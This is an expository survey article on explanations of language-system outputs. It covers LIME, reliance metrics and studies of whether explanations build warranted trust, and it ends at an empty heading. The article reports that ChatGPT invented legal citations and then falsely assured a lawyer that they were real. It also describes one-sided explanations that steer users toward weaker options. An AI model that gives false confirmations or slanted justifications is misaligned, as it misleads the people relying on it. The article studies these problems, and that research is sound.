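# Explaining a language system's output to its users: how explanations are presented and whether they build appropriate trust

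## What is an outcome explanation, and what is it for?

An outcome explanation is information that a system gives its user about why it produced a particular output. In a language system, the output might be a spam label, a translated sentence, a film recommendation or the answer to a question. Research on such explanations belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The field grew as neural networks displaced older methods that anyone with enough patience could read, such as hand-written rules and decision trees (branching series of tests that end in a label). A neural network computes its output from a very large number of numerical weights, and reading them does not reveal the reasons for a given output.

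Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot answers "No" and explains that Brazil is the largest country on the continent but has roughly 213 million of its about 440 million people, or 48 percent. Below the explanation are three links, one to the CIA World Factbook and two to statistics sites. The example comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which people saw replies of this kind, prepared with ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity. The explanation doesn't describe what happened inside the model, but it helps the user decide whether to believe the "No", because the division is easy to check and the links lead to population figures.

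### One output or the whole model

The name of the problem comes from Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, who sorted the research on opaque models by what each method tries to explain. In their notation a black box is a function $b$ that takes a record $x$ (a loan applicant's details, say, or a text in numerical form) and returns a label $b(x)$. To solve the "black box outcome explanation problem", one finds a simpler predictor $c_l$ that people can understand and that mimics $b$, and then derives from the two of them an explanation $e$ for the record in hand:

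$$\varepsilon_l(b, c_l, x) = e$$

The subscript stands for "local". The explanation $e$ might be one path through a decision tree, or a single if-then rule. It has to cover only this one choice, whereas in what Guidotti and colleagues call model explanation, the stand-in has to be understandable as a whole and mimic the black box in general. They also distinguish outcome explanation from inspection, which gives a picture of, for instance, how outputs change with inputs, and from transparent design, which trains an understandable model instead of a black box.

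Guidotti and colleagues measure the stand-in's fidelity, meaning how well its outputs agree with those of the black box. High fidelity does not show that the stand-in works the same way as the black box, because two functions can produce the same labels in quite different ways.

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) raised that worry about stand-in models in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, which applied the outcome explanation problem to language systems. They took the perspective of the end user, someone who did not build the model but wants to understand how it arrived at its result. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 46 explained single predictions. They expected explanations to help end users build trust in a system's predictions and to let them send developers useful feedback.

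Their survey also separates explanations by how they are produced. A self-explaining method uses information the model produces while making the prediction. A post-hoc method performs an additional operation after the prediction is made. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, makes many altered copies of the input, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each word mattered. Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to be accurate, and researchers still disagreed in 2020 about how much attention scores, the most common self-explaining kind for text, really explain.

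### Accounts of the process and justifications of the answer

An explanation can be a process account, which describes what caused the output, for example which words in an email tipped a classifier towards "spam", or a justification, which argues that the output is correct. The Brazil paragraph is a justification. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in its everyday sense, for reasons why an answer is right, and do not assume that those reasons led the model to the answer. A language model writes from left to right, so a sentence about 48 percent that comes after the "No" cannot have caused the "No", though the model may have computed something like it internally before it began to write. It may equally have answered "No" because it had picked up that trivia questions with this phrasing tend to have that answer, and then added correct arithmetic, and the paragraph would read the same.

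With the text classifiers of the 2010s, this was mostly a concern for specialists, and methods like LIME were at least meant to describe the model. Large language models, by contrast, rarely give only an answer. Kim and colleagues point out that the models add supporting details to factual answers and worked steps to mathematical ones. The researchers think this is probably because people prefer longer answers and developers fine-tune models on people's preferences. So chatbot users now get a justification with almost every answer, whether or not they asked for one, in prose that looks much like a person's report of their own thinking.

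Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, made the strongest form of this objection. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model generates the explanation one word at a time, just as it generated the answer. A real account of the mechanism would draw on the weights, the training data or the internal activity behind the answer. If the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot be based on them, and asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not help. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe. He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis held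 it. ChatGPT generated this reply in the same way as the citation, so the reply was no more reliable.

Sarkar's argument depends a good deal on its "if". Current chatbots compute each new word partly from stored intermediate results for the words before it, so some trace of how O came about is available while the model writes E. The argument from architecture does not settle whether E uses that trace, which has to be tested by experiment.

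*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects to Sarkar's criterion itself, because people could not explain themselves by it either. They cannot observe their own neurons, and they explain their decisions with a story at the level of content. Sarkar concedes much of this. He notes that human explanations seldom describe a mechanism and usually serve their purpose, and he thinks users need support for a decision above all. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, and they differ partly over the word "explanation". The word hardly matters to the person asking about Brazil, who can check the arithmetic against the linked figures. But it matters a great deal to an applicant who wants to know whether a screening program marked them down for their surname, because a persuasive case for the rejection would not answer that question.

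### Purposes

Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on what someone wants it for. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, says that evaluators must judge an explanation by its purpose, as they would any other text written for a reader.

The most immediate purpose of an outcome explanation is to help users decide whether to accept an output. Reiter gives the example of a medical system that reads only the patient's record. A doctor who can see both the patient and the entries the advice is based on may notice a symptom missing from the record. Users often don't need to know how the model works to make this decision. Sarkar observes that when a system writes a spreadsheet formula from a request in English, the user needs to know what the formula does, and an explanation of the underlying language model would probably just confuse them.

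An explanation can also help users understand the system, so that they know what to expect from outputs they have not seen yet. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that marks the snow reveals this flaw, which users could not see from a correct "wolf" label alone, and changes what they should expect from the classifier on the next picture.

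Users need a fuller explanation if they are to contest a decision. *AI and My Values* (2026) calls for explanations that show users why a system reached a conclusion, what evidence supports it and how to challenge or correct errors. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's, a London medical school, screened applicants with a computer program that made no reference to ethnicity. The program inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth, and used them to lower some applicants' chances of an interview. To challenge this, an applicant would have needed to know which details had affected the decision. European data-protection law gives some support to this use of explanations, though lawyers dispute how much.

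Explanations can help users give developers feedback. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) reproduces a product review that a classifier narrowly judged to be positive. LIME identified "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps" as the evidence, but the reviewer had written that the handles *didn't* fit comfortably. A user who sees those three words can report a fault that the label alone would hide, especially since the label happened to be right.

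Another purpose of an explanation is to get people to use the system or take its advice. This aim can be legitimate. Reiter notes that doctors and engineers are liable for the recommendations they accept, so they will not use a system they do not trust. But this is the only purpose that an explanation can serve equally well when the output is wrong.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested how well one explanation method can serve three goals: revealing how a model behaves, justifying its predictions, and helping people investigate predictions of which the model is unsure. They devised a task for each goal and tested nine methods on all three tasks, using product reviews and scientific abstracts. Scores ran from −1 to 1. In the first task, people had to tell a poor model from a better one, and no method achieved impressive results. In the justification task, people saw only the top three text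 fragments behind a confident prediction and guessed the category. A method scored well when their guesses matched the model's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. LIME did best overall on this task, with 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, and it still scored 0.64 on both when the model's predictions were wrong. In the investigation task, people saw evidence for and against a low-confidence prediction and had to find the true category. LIME scored 0.02 on reviews and −0.02 on abstracts, about the same as words picked at random. It found good evidence on both sides, which seems to have left people undecided.

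So the method that best justified the model's answers, including the wrong ones, gave almost no help to people who had to reach an answer themselves. The models were small by present standards, and the highlighted fragments are very different from a chatbot's prose. But the conflict between justifying an answer and helping people decide is unusually clear here, because an explanation that led a reader to the model's wrong answer was scored as a successful justification.

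Film recommendations show the same conflict between adoption and the user's own decision. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) offered 129 people sets of three films they had not seen, ranked by how much recommendation algorithms predicted each person would like them. Each film came with a short explanation made up of points from real viewers' reviews. A neutral explanation had two points in favour and two against, while a positively slanted one had three or four in favour and at most one against. When all the explanations were neutral, people chose the lowest-ranked film 32 percent of the time. When only that film's explanation was positively slanted, they chose it 38 percent of the time. This difference is smaller than the margins of error and would be weak evidence alone, but the same change for the middle film raised its share from 28 to 42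 percent. The slanted explanations had this effect by leaving out drawbacks, without any invented claims.

Balog and colleagues state that their explanations do not aim to say why the system recommended a film, so these explanations, like the Brazil paragraph, are justifications. Users appear to prefer one-sided explanations. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), a study of the same sort of recommendation, people rated them above two-sided ones for trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and even transparency. A company that relied on such ratings would therefore choose the one-sided kind, which steered people towards the weaker film. This matters little when someone is choosing a film for the evening, and according to the study, the preference may be specific to low-risk choices.

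### Users, developers and auditors

*Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* (Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues, 2022) asks researchers to state whom an explanation is for as well as what it is for, and lists goals as different as diagnosing a model and auditing it for bias. A developer tuning a system already knows its features and wants to find its faults. An end user, in the contrast drawn by *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025), is relying on one output and may want the explanation itself made simpler. Even experts in the subject can find a system's explanations hard to follow. Reiter once helped show a professor of ecology explanations from a system that classified leaves, and the professor struggled with several because the system used features that he would not have used himself.

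Developers and users can need different texts about the same prediction. Reiter describes a model that puts a man's chance of developing lung cancer within six years at 6 percent. The most accurate explanation lists the inputs: he is 67, white, a high school graduate, has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and has no family history of the disease. A developer can use that list, but most readers will do better with a sentence saying that he may develop lung cancer because of his smoking, even though he has no family history of it. That sentence describes the model less accurately, since the model does not sort its inputs into good and bad signs. It also leaves out the 6 percent figure, which a patient might well want more than any of the inputs.

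An auditor has less use for any explanation of a single decision. At St George's, one applicant's explanation could have shown that a surname affected the decision, but someone had to compare outcomes across many applicants to show that the program disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities as groups.

End users often want no explanation at all. Guidotti and colleagues accept that none is needed when no decision depends on the output, and that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than a bank officer considering a loan. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the risks that chatbot users report, concerns about opaque or hard-to-interpret outputs made up 1.23 percent of the total. Many users cared about the model's reasons only when the stakes were high and they had to verify something. One supposed that an average user would want summaries, "not the entire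 thinking logic".

### The premise about trust

Danilevsky and colleagues explicitly state a premise of much of this research, that explanations help users build trust. In 2020 this was largely an assumption. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 32 had no standard evaluation or only an informal look at some examples, and just nine had people judge the explanations. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate, statistically significant positive correlation between explainability and trust. They concluded that explanation is one of several contributors to trust.

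The premise is roughly right about people's attitudes, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire, but it doesn't establish whether the trust is deserved. An explanation that raised trust in right and wrong answers equally would strengthen the correlation just as much as one that helped people tell them apart. Kim and colleagues also prepared a wrong answer to the Brazil question, again with a paragraph of reasons and a set of links. If the explanations make a user trust both answers a little more, the user has gained nothing from them.

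## When is trust in a language system appropriate, and how is it measured?

Trust in a language system is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Applying this standard requires distinguishing the user's attitude, the user's behaviour and the system's ability, which people usually conflate when they talk about "trusting AI".

Much of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 article on automation, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable (quoted in Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, 2023). Reliance is the person's decision to accept, change or reject the output. Trust and reliance often go together, but neither requires the other. Schemmer and colleagues mention a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that following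 the advice is the best option. Someone who generally trusts the adviser can also turn down a particular recommendation.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a "contract", meaning whatever the user expects the system to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. The contract might be that the model's answers are correct, or that it does not discriminate by race, and a model may be able to keep only one of these. On this account, a person trusts a model when they believe that it will keep the contract and accept that they will be worse off if it doesn't, so trust requires the person to see some risk.

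### Warranted trust

Trust can match a system's ability by luck. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both better interfaces and better models, so this trust may well be right. But the user would trust the model just as much if someone secretly made it worse and left the interface alone, so Jacovi and colleagues call this trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, they propose measuring people's trust, changing the model's real ability (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle), and then measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that, under this definition, trust can be appropriate without being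 warranted.

That test compares whole systems, but a chatbot user has to judge single answers from one system, which gives right and wrong answers in much the same style. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance, but is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. An explanation that reveals where the model does better gives the user grounds to trust it on those cases, even though its average performance is unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For single answers, the test for warranted trust is therefore whether people's acceptance changes when the answer changes from right to wrong.

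An explanation can help here by exposing the model's reasoning, but according to Jacovi and colleagues, only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's own idea of how to settle such a question. A justification like the Brazil paragraph cannot be relied on to give the user that understanding.

### Why reported trust and behaviour move apart

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people each judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. This method gives one number for the whole session, although each person decided 16 times whether to rely on the advice. A rating of 5 doesn't show which advice the person followed or whether that advice was right.

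Reliance also depends on things other than trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, list time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence, and argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire agreed with the system's advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with trust scores accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in agreement.

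Explanations can change how much people rely on a system without changing how much they say they trust it. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words behind a classifier's advice, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 39 percent of the time instead of 30 percent, while average trust barely differed (4.40 against 4.45). In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Half of them received explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. This group reported somewhat higher trust, yet fewer of them ever switched to the system's suggestion (7 people against 10). Only 31 participants filled in the trust questionnaire and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that reported trust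 and reliance can move in opposite directions.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Measuring appropriate reliance requires counting which of the system's outputs people accept.

### Measures of reliance

Let $a$ be the share of the system's outputs that are right, $r$ the share of right outputs that users accept, and $w$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then $w$ is the rate of overreliance and $1-r$ the rate of underreliance. Discrimination is the gap between the two acceptance rates:

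$$\text{discrimination} = r - w$$

Team accuracy is the share of all decisions that come out right, either because the user accepted a right output or because they rejected a wrong one:

$$\text{team accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

This formula suits a choice between two options, where rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With more options, a user can reject one wrong answer and pick another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts "error recovery" only when the user also finds the correct solution.

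False trust, a measure from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,w}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, users accept 56 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The last column is for a user who accepts everything.

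| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Team accuracy | 66% | 76% | 80% |
| False trust | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The measures support different decisions about whether to release the explanations. With explanations, users accept more of the right answers, and the team makes ten more correct decisions per hundred. Both results favor release. But users also accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10, so a colleague responsible for errors would want to stop it. False trust has risen by only three points, but discrimination has halved. Team accuracy, at 76, is also below the figure in the last column, which means users would have done better by accepting every answer and raises the question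 of why they are deciding at all.

Team accuracy rises here because the system gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Users accept 20 percentage points more of the right answers, which adds 16 correct decisions per 100, and 30 points more of the wrong answers, which removes 6. With a system that is 80 percent accurate, team accuracy falls only if acceptance of wrong answers grows more than four times as much as acceptance of right ones.

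Schoeffer and colleagues supply a baseline that helps to separate accepting more from judging better. If users accept a share $A$ of all outputs and cannot tell right from wrong, their expected accuracy is

$$(1-a) + (2a-1)\,A$$

In the example, users accept 66 percent of answers without explanations and 88 percent with them. Accepting answers at random at those rates would give 59.6 and 72.8 correct decisions per hundred. Users made 6.4 more correct decisions than that without explanations, and 3.2 more with them. So explanations added about 13 correct decisions by leading users to accept more answers, but removed about 3 by making them worse at choosing which to accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates two kinds of loss: the loss from following a system too often or too rarely, and the loss from failing to tell its good recommendations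 from its bad ones.

This pattern also occurs in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without them (40.0 percent), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

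Discrimination may not always be the right goal for a designer. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a system's errors are random, so that nobody can spot them, people who care about accuracy should always follow the system when it is better than they are on average. By that reasoning, the explanations in the example moved users towards the best policy open to them. But a single line stating that the system is right 80 percent of the time might do that just as well, without a reason for each answer.

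The reasoning also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The explanations prevent 16 needless rejections but lead users to accept 6 more errors, so they do more harm than good if accepting an error is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless rejection. That is probably not the case for film recommendations, but it very likely is for drug doses.

Any of these measures can be misleading on its own. A user who accepts 25 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones has the same 20-point discrimination as the users without explanations, but makes only 39 correct decisions in a hundred. Palod and colleagues point out that false trust can be low because people accept hardly anything. It can also be low because the system is rarely wrong. Someone who accepts every answer from a system with 95 percent accuracy has false trust of 5 percent and no discrimination. If a study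 reports the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers and the system's accuracy, readers can calculate the other measures.

### Taking account of the user's own answer

Acceptance rates have a weakness that Schemmer and colleagues set out to repair. When a user's final answer agrees with the system's, the user may have followed the system or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right:

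$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

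To calculate these ratios for the invented example, suppose also that the 100 questions had yes-or-no answers, that users first wrote down their own, agreeing with the system on 50 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, and that they never abandoned an answer the system confirmed. Without explanations, users then changed only six answers, all from wrong to right. RAIR is 6 out of 30, or 20 percent, and RSR is 10 out of 10. With explanations, RAIR is 22 out of 30, or 73 percent, and RSR drops to 4 out of 10.

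The 10 wrong answers that users accepted without explanations were not evidence of overreliance, because these users would have made all of those mistakes alone. In the six additional cases that came with the explanations, users gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The explanations also helped users correct 16 more of their own mistakes, a benefit partly hidden in the acceptance rates because they included 50 answers on which everyone already agreed. RAIR reflects only this benefit and RSR only the harm, so a designer who saw just one of them would misjudge the explanations. The two measures can also diverge in real studies. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples were associated with higher RAIR and lower RSR.

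These more precise measures exclude cases where the user and the system initially agree, which leaves only 40 of the 100 questions in the invented example. They also make results harder to compare across studies. When the user's first answer, the advice and the final decision are all wrong, the case counts as overreliance in a study based on acceptance rates but is left out of one based on RAIR and RSR. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, ten took each approach and two used a third, with no agreement on a common measure. Schemmer and colleagues also set a threshold for a whole study, under which people rely appropriately only if they achieve complementary performance, meaning that they decide more accurately with the system than either they or the system would alone. The users in the example miss this threshold in both conditions, because 66 and 76 are both below the system's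 80.

### What a study's design allows it to show

The system's accuracy in an experiment decides what team accuracy means. If exactly half the outputs are right, the formula reduces to

$$\text{team accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - w)$$

and people can no longer gain by accepting more of everything. With the acceptance rates of the invented example, team accuracy would fall from 60 to 55 percent when the explanations arrive, so the same change in behaviour that looked like a ten-point gain becomes a five-point loss. Palod and colleagues accordingly showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles on which the system was right six times out of ten. A balanced set also supplies enough errors to study, since a participant who saw ten answers from a system with 95 percent accuracy would often meet no wrong answer at all.

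Longer conversations need a different measure, because they rarely contain a single output to accept or reject. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and measured how much the errors affected participants' finished quizzes, summaries and travel plans.

People adjust to the system they are using, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that they rely too much on highly capable systems and too little on weak ones. Acceptance rates from an experiment that sets accuracy artificially low, at 50 percent, therefore may not hold for a chatbot that is nearly always right.

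RAIR and RSR can be measured only if users give their own answer before seeing the system's, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked them to. Answering first may also change the behaviour under study. The Eurovision participants switched, on average, in only 8 percent of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and Spillner and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer made people reluctant to change it. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice at once, partly because people making real decisions often don't form a separate answer first. This seems more realistic for chatbots, since people often ask them questions because they have no answer of their own.

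Paying participants for correct answers gives them something to lose. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, and Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement. Even these small sums address an objection from Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing is at risk. But payment can discourage participants from checking answers when the system is much better than they are. If the system is 80 percent accurate, a participant who cannot spot its errors earns the most by accepting every answer unread.

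An experiment on explanations also needs a group, or a stage, in which people see the system's answer without an explanation. Otherwise, the effect of the answer is counted as an effect of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. Participants got 37.0 percent right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the system's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing the explanation. Comparing only the first and last steps would have suggested that explanations add nearly 12 points, but the whole gain came from the answer. The explanation raised only people's confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that an explanation's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of alternatives, one of which should be no explanation.

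Participants who can solve a problem themselves may ignore the explanation, and then the experiment measures their knowledge. Palod and colleagues gave problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam to high-school graduates, who they expected could follow an explanation in physics or mathematics but not work out the answer themselves. With such users, a difference between groups is more likely to come from the explanations. But because participants could not look anything up, the experiment could not detect whether an explanation helps people check an answer. The paragraph about Brazil, for example, is useful mainly because it shows readers which two population figures to look up.

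## How is an explanation produced and put in front of a user?

Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish two jobs in producing an outcome explanation: deriving a "raw explanation", such as a list of importance scores, and presenting it to the end user. AI scientists and engineers typically do the first, and interface designers ideally do the second. The same scores can be shown as a column of numbers, a line of coloured words or a sentence, and users may interpret each quite differently.

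Suppose a classifier reads the beer review "Flat but delicious" and gives it an 80 percent chance of being positive. (The review and the numbers are invented.) A user who sees only the label "positive" might wonder whether the classifier took "flat" into account.

### Scoring the words with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each word mattered by altering the input. LIME uses only the probabilities the classifier returns for the altered texts, so it works without access to the classifier's internals.

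LIME first turns the review into a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is missing. The classifier may use a very different representation internally, but a user could make nothing of that one. LIME then deletes words at random and queries the classifier on each altered version. This review has only seven versions with at least one word left, so a table can hold them all:

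| Version of the review | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Closeness weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat but delicious | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| but delicious | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Flat delicious | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Flat but | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| delicious | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| but | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Flat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The closeness weight makes versions that resemble the original count for more:

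$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the original review $x$ and the altered version $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight drops as the distance grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which is about 0.18 when one of the three words is missing and 0.42 when two are. With $\sigma = 0.28$, the weights are 0.65 and 0.10.

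LIME next looks for a linear model $g$ that stays as close as possible to the classifier $f$ on these versions. It minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for version $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

For the beer review the best fit is

$$g = 0.25 - 0.17\,(\text{flat}) + 0.14\,(\text{but}) + 0.55\,(\text{delicious})$$

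Each word in brackets stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The last step is to colour the words by weight, with "delicious" in strong green, "but" in pale green and "flat" in pale red.

The linear model is within 0.04 of the classifier for the full review and for versions with one word missing, but it is off by as much as 0.15 for single words. This is by design, because the linear model is only meant to describe how the classifier behaves around this one review. If all seven versions counted equally, the weight of "flat" would be −0.26 instead of −0.17.

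The weight of "but", +0.14, is harder to interpret because it combines two different effects. Deleting "but" lowers the probability by 0.20 when "flat" is in the review, but raises it by 0.05 when "flat" is absent. So "but" matters mainly because it softens "flat", and colouring separate words cannot show this interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the input.

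A 50-word review has more than a quadrillion possible versions, so LIME tests only a sample of them. Using 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Another run draws different samples and can produce somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because it gives more weight to samples closer to the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too important to overlook. A plain coloured display doesn't show it, because a pale green word looks the same whether or not another run would have left it white.

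LIME also keeps the explanation short. It chooses the model with the lowest total of the weighted error $\mathcal{L}$ and a complexity penalty, $\Omega(g)$. For text, the penalty is zero up to a limit of $K$ words and infinite beyond it, so the user never sees more than $K$ words. In practice, LIME first picks the $K$ words with a regression method that drives weak weights to zero, then fits the weights again. With a limit of two, "but" drops out of the beer explanation, and the other weights become +0.52 for "delicious" and −0.20 for "flat". The limit reflects how many words a person can take in, which is a question of presentation, but it also changes the scores. Producing an explanation and presenting it are therefore less separate than Danilevsky and colleagues' division suggests.

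Even with these limits, a short list of words can reveal what a classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test posts. LIME's explanation for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A blog post on the method, *LIME*, tests such weights on a similar classifier that gave a document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to 0.31, and the new probability was close to that.

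### The same prediction in other forms

Instead of colouring words, a system could show the user a similar review from its training data, such as "Thin but tasty", which a person had labelled positive. The user then has to work out what the two reviews have in common. A rule would make the pattern explicit, such as "if a review contains 'delicious' and does not contain 'not', label it positive". Danilevsky and colleagues point out that users need to be able to follow raw rules, trees and programs, so these may suit more advanced users. They also note that a simple template can turn a rule into ordinary language.

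Templates work for scores too. A program can fill in the blank in "The word that mattered most to this prediction was ___" with the top word from LIME. A language model can write a smoother explanation, such as "The reviewer finds the beer flat, but calling it delicious shows that they enjoyed it overall." The developer can give the language model LIME's weights and ask it to put them into words, or give it only the review and the classifier's label and ask for a reason. In the second case, the explanation uses no information about the classifier except its label. The text may be identical either way, so the user cannot tell which method the developer chose.

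Putting scores into words can also change how a reader interprets them. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives the example of a model that rated a loan applicant a good credit risk. SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs, scored the size of the loan at +0.13 and the applicant's age at −0.12, with smaller negative scores for three other details. One version of the explanation lists these numbers in sentences. The plus sign means "towards bad risk", but because the prediction was "good", a reader could easily take +0.13 as a point in the applicant's favour. The narrative version avoids this misreading by describing the loan as a push towards bad risk and the applicant's age as the strongest counterweight. But it also describes the model as starting with the loan amount and then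 shifting its assessment, although SHAP scores do not represent a sequence of events.

Cedro and Martens favour narrative explanations. They compared explanation methods on six datasets using automatic measures of how story-like each text was, but these measures don't show that readers understand the model better. Cedro and Martens also acknowledge that language models are harder to control than templates and can invent details.

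Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether more fluent wording makes an explanation more informative. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without seeing an explanation of the first answer. A stiff template that quoted the passage's highest-scoring sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the top-scoring evidence as one concise, fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting lost some of the passage's exact wording. Templates that named single words made almost no difference (between −1.1 and +0.6 points). These results suggest that an explanation that reads well isn't necessarily more informative,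 though the effects might differ for human readers, since the reader in this experiment was a language model.

### From highlighted words to prose

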